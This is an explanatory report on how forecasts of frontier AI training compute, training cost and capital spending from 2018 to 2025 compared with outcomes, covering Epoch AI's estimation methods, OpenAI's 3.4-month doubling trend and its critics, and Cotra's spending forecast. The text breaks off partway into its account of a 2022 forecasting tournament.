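# How forecasts of AI training compute, training cost and capital spending compared with what happened, 2020 to 2025

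## How training compute, training cost and capital spending are measured

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern what AI systems will be able to do, but some concern how much computation developers will use to build the largest models, what that computation will cost, and how much companies will spend on data centers. Researchers, forecasting platforms, financial analysts and company executives have published forecasts of these amounts since 2018, and many of the dates they named have now passed. Comparing the forecasts with what happened is difficult because developers often don't disclose the amounts, and because "the cost of training a model" has several meanings, which can give figures that differ by a factor of twenty.

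A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by having it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. A training run is the computation that produces one model this way, excluding the experiments that led up to it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, called FLOP, in that run. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the largest known run of 2025 took more than a thousand times as many. Training runs use specialized chips, mainly Nvidia's GPUs (the A100 and its successor, the H100) and Google's TPUs.

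### Estimating training compute

Most figures for individual runs come from a public database that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI maintains. *Estimation*, its staff's guide to filling in missing values, describes two main methods.

Epoch AI prefers to count the operations when it can. Running one token forward through a model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections afterwards takes about twice as much again. A standard language model therefore needs about six FLOP per parameter per token:

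training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI did this calculation for GPT-3 in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula leaves out the attention operation, which OpenAI said usually accounts for less than 10 percent of the total. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula must count only the active parameters, so an outsider also needs to know that fraction.

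The other method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to test the two methods against each other. The model card, as reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100-hours. An H100 peaks at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI infrastructure, cites Meta for a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. Together these give 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting operations instead, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, the figure Meta published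 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The hardware estimate is 10 to 24 percent higher, perhaps because the chip-hours include idle time or repeated work. The two results are close, but only because the utilization is known. Guessing it from the usual range would give anything from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵.

Published utilization figures depend on the definition used. *MLSYSIM* reports that Google's PaLM, a 2022 model, had a utilization of 57.8 percent by one definition and 46.2 percent by another. The higher figure includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, so using it by mistake would inflate an estimate of the model's compute by a quarter.

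In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, so outside estimates rely on leaks. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, sold subscribers of the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis an account drawn from "many sources". According to leaked figures that also appear in Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, training used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilization. At the A100's peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, this gives 1.9 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its list of the largest models. The agreement supports only the arithmetic, since Epoch AI's figure also relies on secondhand reporting about the hardware and duration.

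When there are not even leaked figures, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses them to estimate the compute behind an undisclosed model's scores. In Epoch AI's tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was too high by a factor of 4.6. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do a lot of extra computation while answering, so their high scores may owe less to training.

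Epoch AI grades its entries by how uncertain they are. A "Confident" figure should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30, each with 90 percent confidence. The documentation gives GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, but the list of the largest models labels it "Likely".

### What a training run costs

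Chips outlast the run that uses them, which is why there is no single answer to what a run costs. The most detailed public study is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Their preferred measure, the amortized cost, charges a run only for the value that the hardware loses during training, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year, because newer chips offer more performance per dollar. For a run of a few months the formula is close to:

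amortized hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × years of training × 0.32

The 0.32 is the same depreciation, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, converted to a continuous yearly rate by multiplying by the natural logarithm of 10.

GPT-4 shows how much this lowers the estimated cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Training finished in August 2022 and, according to Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, took 90 to 100 days, so it began around May. On Cottier and colleagues' assumptions, buyers had by then had the chips for about 21 months, and the chips were worth about 57 percent of their purchase price, or $455 million. A 95-day run used up about 8 percent of that value, or $38 million. Electricity brings the total close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

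A company that rents its chips pays a market rate per chip-hour instead. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. They expect these estimates to overstate what developers pay, since most own their hardware or negotiate private deals. The leaked GPT-4 figures include a rental estimate of about $63 million, at roughly $1 per A100-hour. For Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, both methods gave Epoch AI the same estimate of $490 million.

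Neither measure covers the experiments, failed attempts and salaries behind a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Applying the median raises GPT-4's amortized hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. For the four models they studied, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost and hardware 47 to 64 percent. If hardware's share for GPT-4 was in that range, its total development cost was between $140 million and $190 million. The essay *Report on frontier model training* uses company spending instead and puts the cost at about half a billion dollars, based partly on leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022.

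Later accounts suggest that the final run is an even smaller part of what companies spend on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6 and 12.3 percent for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. These shares do not contradict the earlier multiplier, because they compare final runs with all of a company's spending on research computing, including basic research and models it never releases, whereas Cottier and colleagues tried to isolate the development of one model. When a laboratory is said to have "spent $5 billion on training", perhaps a tenth of that went into the models the public saw.

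The cost of GPT-4 was $40 million, $63 million, $140 to $190 million, $500 million or $800 million, depending on the measure. A forecast of a billion-dollar training run for 2023 would have been 25 times too high if it meant amortized cost, but nearly right if it meant the purchase price of the hardware. The choice of measure can matter more than the quality of the forecast, and forecasters have not always stated which measure they used.

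Training runs also rank differently by cost than by compute. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took more than twice the compute of GPT-4, but Cottier and colleagues estimate that it had a lower amortized cost, $30 million. Google designs its own TPUs, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's markup. Cottier and colleagues assume a cost of about $5,000 per TPU, compared with a price of $15,000 for an A100 in 2020.

These estimates are rough. The study's 90 percent range for amortized costs on GPUs is 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. The range for TPUs is wider still. Independently reported costs could be found for only two models, and comparing them with the estimates gave mixed results. For OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, the reported cost was $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $700,000.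 For BLOOM, another open model of similar size, the likely cost of about $1.2 million fell between the two estimates, nearer the amortized one.

Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of levels, because an error that affects every model by the same factor cancels out. Across 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they appeared, Cottier and colleagues found that amortized cost rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs based on rental prices rose 2.5-fold a year. If the amortized trend continued from GPT-4, a single run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. The data stop at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a higher estimate of 3.5-fold a year for the growth in training costs.

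Capital spending is everything a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The largest cloud and data-center companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, with Oracle in some counts), report it every quarter, so forecasts can be compared with a published figure. Several also issue forecasts of their own spending, called guidance. But the totals mix AI chips with ordinary cloud servers, offices and, at Amazon, warehouses. They also count a cluster at its full purchase price, and they count it for the company that owns it. OpenAI owned little hardware in 2024, as Epoch AI notes, so the machines that trained its models were counted in Microsoft's capital spending.

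### The largest training runs, 2020 to 2025

The table lists landmark language-model runs from the period. Every cost in it is an outside estimate.

| Model | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the compute figure | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Disclosed | $4 million amortized, including experiments |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed | – |
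| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate from leaked hardware details | $40 million amortized; $800 million to buy the hardware |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate from hardware details and test scores | $30 million amortized |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate from company statements | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate from company statements | $490 million, amortized or rented |

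*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the PaLM figure, which is roughly eight times the training compute of GPT-3. The disclosed figures end with PaLM. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates its compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and gives that estimate its top grade for precision, but two other sources imply lower figures. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported Musk's statement that pretraining, the main phase of training, took ten times the compute of Grok 2, which would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2. The trade publication R&D World gives about 200 million GPU-hours, or between 2 and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at typical utilization on H100s. All of these figures are above 10²⁶ and within a factor of about two of Epoch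 AI's estimate, so it is safe to say that Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP, though its exact compute is uncertain.

The estimates for Grok 4 are similarly doubtful. Epoch AI assumes that training took 246 million H100-hours and calls xAI's public statements "often vague". To perform the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours, the chips would have needed 57 percent utilization at standard 16-bit precision, which is above the usual range. They may have used faster, lower-precision arithmetic, or the estimate of either hours or FLOP may be somewhat off.

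### Scoring a forecast

A useful first measure of a miss is the error factor, the outcome divided by the forecast. An error factor of 5 means that the outcome was five times the forecast, and 0.2 means that it was a fifth. But a factor of 5 is a small miss for something that grows fivefold every year and a huge one for something that grows 10 percent. Dividing logarithms corrects for this:

error in years = log(error factor) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

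Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier language models, those near the top by training compute, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 4 to 6). At that rate, a forecast of training compute that was 7.6 times too low was about 1.3 years late (log 7.6 / log 5 = 1.26), meaning that compute reached the predicted level about 15 months before the predicted date. For amortized cost, which grew 2.4-fold a year, the same factor amounts to 2.3 years. A negative result means that the forecaster expected growth too soon.

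The same conversion applies to uncertainty in the outcome. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3, which is the margin on Epoch AI's best grade of estimate, equals about eight months of growth, and a factor of 10 equals 17 months. No one can fairly call a compute forecast wrong by half a year when the outcome is uncertain by more than that.

A forecasting question "resolves" when events settle the answer, but the data on training compute can be incomplete or revised. Epoch AI counted 70 notable new models in 2023 and had compute figures for only 44 of them. Developers also announce models some time after training them, so the record for a given date can change months later. Outside researchers revise their estimates too. Cottier and colleagues first published their study with 45 models and an estimate that rental costs grew 2.6-fold a year. They later revised these figures to 41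 models and 2.5-fold, but the headline growth estimate stayed at 2.4-fold a year.

Revisions of that size do no harm, but the estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok 3, are a bigger problem. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a value it inferred from test scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, however, Epoch AI assumes that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30 percent utilization, the low ends of both ranges imply about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high ends imply more than 4 × 10²⁶. The answer to a question about how many models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by a given date could therefore depend on which Epoch AI page the judge consulted.

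Regulation may give governments better figures for training compute, though notifying a regulator does not make those figures public. Under European Union guidelines of July 2025, developers must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and must keep records of how they estimated the compute, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The estimates must be accurate to within 30 percent, a much tighter margin than outsiders can achieve, according to *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, from the marketing-news site PPC Land. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss the same two estimation methods and the need for a standard one in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service.

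In mid-2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known, about a year after the model's release. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, a run of around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP should have appeared by then. Either growth at the frontier has slowed, or a developer has trained a larger model without giving outsiders enough information to estimate its compute.

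## OpenAI's 2018 finding that training compute doubled every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the training compute of about 15 well-known systems. The earliest was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, and the latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that Google's laboratory DeepMind published in late 2017. Over those five years, the compute used in the largest training run grew more than 300,000-fold. The line of best fit gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, or 11.5-fold growth a year. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold rise over the same period.

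OpenAI first rounded the doubling time to 3.5 months. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which the forecasting research group AI Impacts published a day after OpenAI's post, preserves the original wording. The caption of OpenAI's graph gave 3.43 months. The change in rounding matters little, since projections using 3.4 and 3.5 months differ by a factor of only 1.7 even by July 2025.

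Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in a training run where they could. Otherwise, they estimated them from the number of chips and the training time, assuming 33 percent utilization for GPUs. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five or six days, the estimate from chips and time is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and counting operations gives 0.0054. Other estimates were rougher. For Google's 2016 translation system, they multiplied the compute of the published run by about 32 because the production version used far more data. For a 2016 project in which a program searched for good network designs, they counted the training of 12,800 small networks as one result.

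OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's training compute to within a factor of 2 or 3. That was accurate enough to describe such a steep rise, because a threefold error in the estimate for the first or last system would change the doubling time by only about 0.3 months.

### What OpenAI expected to happen next

Amodei and Hernandez gave no figure for any future date, but they saw "multiple reasons to believe that the trend in the graph could continue". Startups were designing AI chips, researchers could combine several new ways of spreading one training run over many chips, and companies could train models on some of the many chips they owned for running finished ones. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend might last several more years given enough economic incentive, but they also wrote that cost would eventually limit it and that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last. They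 concluded that no one should feel sure the growth would stop in the near future, and that it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of 2018. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI described itself as "very uncertain" about future compute use but still saw many reasons why the growth could continue.

In June 2018, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman cited the 300,000-fold rise at a hearing of the US House of Representatives, after a congressman asked why Brockman described much faster AI progress than the government's own auditors did (IPWatchdog, 2018). *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) quotes Brockman's forecast from a hearing that summer, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", with existing hardware technologies and no breakthroughs.

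Brockman's forecast that compute would double every 3.5 months for five years implied growth of about 140,000-fold. The largest known training run at the time of the hearing was AlphaGo Zero's. GPT-4's, the largest known five years later, used about 130 times as much compute, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,100.

### Extending the trend to 2025

The same calculation works for any date. Carey put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Starting there in October 2017, the trend gives:

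compute on the trend = 1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(months since October 2017 ÷ 3.4)

GPT-3 came out 31 months later, enough time for 9.1 doublings, or about 560-fold growth. A model on the trend would have used 8.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³. The table repeats the calculation for two later models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates. The last column shows how many years of fivefold annual growth would close the gap.

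| Model | Months after AlphaGo Zero | Compute on the trend (FLOP) | Actual compute (FLOP) | Error factor | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 31 | 8.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.0035 (280 times too high) | −3.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 65 | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.00023 (4,400 times too high) | −5.2 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 93 | 2.8 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.000018 (55,000 times too high) | −6.8 |

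The first model in Epoch AI's list to pass the level that the trend gives for May 2020 was Grok 3, in February 2025.

These errors depend heavily on the starting point. AlphaGo Zero was the highest point on OpenAI's graph, and a line fitted through all the points can pass well below it. Lohn and Musser (2022) used such a line in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its value when GPT-3 came out was 20,000 petaflop/s-days, about a fiftieth of the value in the table. Measured from their line, the trend was 5.5 times too high for GPT-3, about 80 times for GPT-4 and about 1,100 times for Grok 4. The 3.4-month trend was therefore too high by a factor of either 5.5 or 280 in 2020, depending on the starting point, and by 2025 it had failed from both.

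### The first checks

Almost three years after OpenAI's post, Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added the largest recent experiments to OpenAI's graph. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once since 2018, compared with about ten times in the three years before 2018. To stay on the trend, a run in 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

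The finding of a slowdown depended partly on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II. An earlier outside estimate had put its training compute at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept the trend roughly on course. That estimate assumed that all 600 of AlphaStar's agents had trained for the full 14 days that DeepMind mentioned. Lyzhov interpreted DeepMind's description to mean that the agents trained one after another during those 14 days, and got about 2 × 10²³ FLOP from figures in a later paper. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold them, and lowered the estimate to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which made the slowdown look more severe.

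Lyzhov was right that the trend had ended, but the near-standstill that followed did not last. GPT-4 used 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and came out 34 months later, which is a doubling every 5.6 months.

That is very close to the rate Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had calculated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a year before GPT-4's release. They collected 123 notable systems from 1952 onward and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months. In Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), they suggested that many analyses built on OpenAI's figure had been biased toward rapid developments by a factor of about two. Differences in doubling time compound, so after five years, compute projections at 3.4 and 5.7 months differ by a factor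 of about 140.

### Why the trend did not last

OpenAI's small sample explains little of the difference between its estimate and the later one by Sevilla and colleagues. When they restricted their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they had 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. Amodei and Hernandez's estimate was therefore about right for those years.

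The small sample hid how uncertain the growth rate was. Even with 31 systems, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months. Projected over the 93 months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the two ends of that range give training compute estimates that differ by a factor of 300,000. Even the slower rate would have given an estimate about ten times too high for Grok 4.

AlphaGo Zero was a poor starting point because it used unusually large amounts of compute for its time. A reader of Sevilla and colleagues' follow-up post, *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute* (2022), calculated from their data that AlphaGo Master, a predecessor from January 2017, had used 22 times the compute of any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as AlphaGo Master within the year. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, AlphaGo Zero remained the largest run until August 2021, ahead of GPT-3,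 whereas Carey's and Lyzhov's estimates put it somewhat below GPT-3. One of the researchers replied that they were sympathetic to treating both Go programs as off the trend. DeepMind was willing to spend far more on Go than anyone was spending on other systems, and most of the compute went into simulating games, as Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* notes.

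A projection that starts from AlphaGo Zero but uses the slower doubling time of 5.7 months is 22 times too high for GPT-3, 21 times too high for GPT-4 and 26 times too high for Grok 4. The error hardly grows, so 5.7 months was close to the right rate for the following eight years, and AlphaGo Zero used 20 to 25 times as much compute as the trend in later models implies for its date. The starting point accounts for a factor of 22 in the 280-fold overestimate for GPT-3, and OpenAI's rate accounts for a factor of 13. For Grok 4, the rate accounts for a factor of about 2,100.

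The AlphaGo systems also made OpenAI's rate look faster, because they came at the end of the graph. Sevilla and colleagues separated seven unusually large systems of 2015 to 2017, most of them corporate flagship projects, from the rest. Excluding those seven lengthens the doubling time for OpenAI's period from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which accounts for less than half of the difference between 3.7 and 5.7 months.

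The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months before AlphaZero and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months for the two periods together. The combined figure is longer than either because they fitted each period separately, and the first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP while the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹. This twentyfold drop occurs because the later sample begins with many smaller systems. An average over "notable" systems therefore depends a good deal on which systems count as notable, and it may not describe the largest runs.

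For the largest runs, the best explanation is that early growth was cheap. AlexNet needed two gaming cards. By OpenAI's account, most projects up to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large projects from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. A laboratory could multiply its compute by ten for a few thousand dollars with off-the-shelf hardware. But Carey quotes a report that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero on hardware costing as much as $35 million, shared with other projects, and another tenfold increase would have been a major investment for any company. Epoch AI similarly attributes the slowdown it finds around 2018 to developers needing large dedicated clusters beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, though it says it is not confident in this explanation.

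If cost caused the slowdown, growth should have slowed among the largest training runs and continued among ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues found this pattern. Training compute for ordinary systems doubled every 4.5 months before AlphaZero and every 4.2 months after it. For the largest systems, the doubling time rose from 3.0 months to 8.7, and the confidence intervals (2.1 to 3.5 and 5.4 to 14.6) do not overlap. There were only 7 large systems in the first group and 15 in the second, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Sevilla and colleagues list other possible causes, including the global chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computing clusters and companies keeping big models secret. The chip shortage began in 2020, too late to have started the slowdown.

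Sevilla and colleagues' separate trend for the largest systems, a doubling every 9.9 months, would also have been a poor forecast. Extended from GPT-3, it underestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of six and Grok 4's by a factor of 21, which puts it nearly two years late. They had warned that the apparent slowdown among large systems might be noise. Their faster rate for all systems, a doubling every 5.7 months, predicted record training runs better, though they had not offered it as a forecast for those.

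### Predictions that cost would end the trend

Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey argued in a guest post for AI Impacts that rising costs would limit how long the 3.4-month trend could last. The argument requires only three numbers: the cost of the largest experiment, the growth rate of that cost and the most that anyone could pay.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold in a little under a year, while the price of a given amount of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, and Carey took that as the most a company could spend on one experiment. That is 2,000 times $10 million, or 3.3 factors of ten,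 which Carey converted to about 3.5 to 4.5 years of growth. A government willing to spend 1 percent of US GDP, as on the Manhattan Project, could spend $200 billion and sustain the trend for 5 to 6 years. New hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years, for a total of about ten.

Carey calculated that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this small error brings the limits forward by three to six months but changes nothing important.

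By the same reasoning, the limits on spending were closer than OpenAI's post implied. Amodei and Hernandez believed that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and wrote that "absolute limits remain far away" because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if compute had kept growing at the 2018 rate and prices had followed Carey's trends, the cost of hardware for the largest run would have risen from $5 million to $1 trillion, a factor of 200,000, in six or seven years.

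The trend did not outlast Carey's limits, but those were upper bounds, as Carey said, and it ended long before any company came near spending $20 billion. GPT-4 was trained in 2022, the year the trend would have reached Carey's limit for companies. It cost roughly $90 million in amortized hardware and energy, including experiments, which is less than a hundredth of that limit. Cottier and colleagues estimate that amortized costs rose 2.4-fold a year, whereas staying on OpenAI's trend would have required them to rise six- to ninefold a year. Companies could have paid for a few more years of the old growth rate but evidently did not think the results would be worth it, a possibility Carey had mentioned.

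Lohn and Musser made the cost argument again in January 2022, using cloud prices. They calculated that renting Google's TPUs cost about $450 per petaflop/s-day at the chips' maximum speed. By the end of 2021, a model on their trend line would have needed more than one million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost more than $450 million. On the same trend, the cost would match that of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), by October 2022 and that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. It would exceed US GDP in June 2026.

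Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the GDP date would come only 11 months later. Chip supply imposed a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips entered data centers each year, and found that by the end of 2025 one model on the trend line would need every data-center chip in the world for three years. Even if they had undercounted the chips tenfold, that date would come only about a year later, because the trend line rises 11.5-fold a year.

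They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have broken. It had, and their own figures showed this more clearly than they acknowledged. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3", but they also put the total rise at 600,000-fold. Over the 92 months between the two models, that is a doubling every 4.8 months, and almost all of the rise had happened by the end of 2017.

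Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would come next. They thought compute would keep growing, but that future progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and specialized applications than on massive increases in compute. They suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI had shifted its focus from bigger models to products based on GPT-3, but OpenAI began training GPT-4 about four months later. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, still gave a doubling time of roughly six months for the training compute of notable models.

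Lohn and Musser were much closer when they estimated the needs of particular models. They calculated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times the parameters of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 took about half that compute, and the leaked estimate of its cost, based on rental prices, was $63 million. Their compute estimate was close partly by luck, because they had chosen the model's size for illustration. They also estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they called well within the budget of a nation-state. By their figures, that run would take about 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A private company, xAI, passed that level three years later with Grok 3, and Epoch AI puts the cost of the slightly larger Grok 4 at about a quarter of Lohn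 and Musser's estimate.

Lohn (2023) returned to the subject in *Scaling AI*, published in December 2023. By then the compute of the largest models was indeed growing more slowly than in the 2010s. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also reports that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. But Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra that month, and 14 months later xAI announced Grok 3, which used about nine times as much training compute.

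## Ajeya Cotra's billion-dollar training run and the superforecasters' 35 million dollars

The failure of OpenAI's trend did not settle how much a company would pay for one training run. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024. Cotra's figure was about 29 times theirs, although her date was at most a year later and they had two more years of evidence and a much shorter period to forecast.

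### How Cotra reached a billion dollars

Cotra needed a spending forecast for *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long report on when developers might build transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change the world economy drastically. Cotra estimated how much compute training such a system would take, using biological comparisons such as the amount of computation in a human brain. The report then asks when a developer could afford that much:

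affordable compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

Better algorithms lower the requirement over time. Cotra forecast spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress separately, so others can check each forecast.

The spending forecast started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which Cotra estimated had taken 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. Cotra guessed that companies had already completed unpublished runs two to eight times as large. Going from $1 million to $1 billion by 2025 would take ten doublings in the cost of the largest run, or one about every six months. Cotra considered this consistent with the recent pace of growth and with the budgets of companies such as Google. Cotra also thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced only promising research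 or modest commercial value. A more conservative version of the forecast was $300 million.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison Hadshar wrote with the tournament's organizers, also quotes two nearer-term forecasts from Cotra. Cotra thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Both forecasts covered secret runs as well as published ones. They implied that costs would grow fourfold in 2021, then more slowly, by 12.5-fold over the next three or four years, to reach the 2025 figure of $1 billion.

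For later decades, Cotra based the spending forecast on what companies could pay. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Their market values were about ten times their cash, and Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a project as lucrative as TAI. By 2040, a company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one. Cotra expected the whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run. To reach that level from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double roughly every two years. Cotra capped spending on one run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind.

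In August 2022, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. The superforecasters were working on the same question that month.

### The tournament's question

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* lists 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters as well as experts on threats to humanity's survival. They worked in teams through four stages, exchanging written arguments and summarizing them in team rationales. The incentives rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

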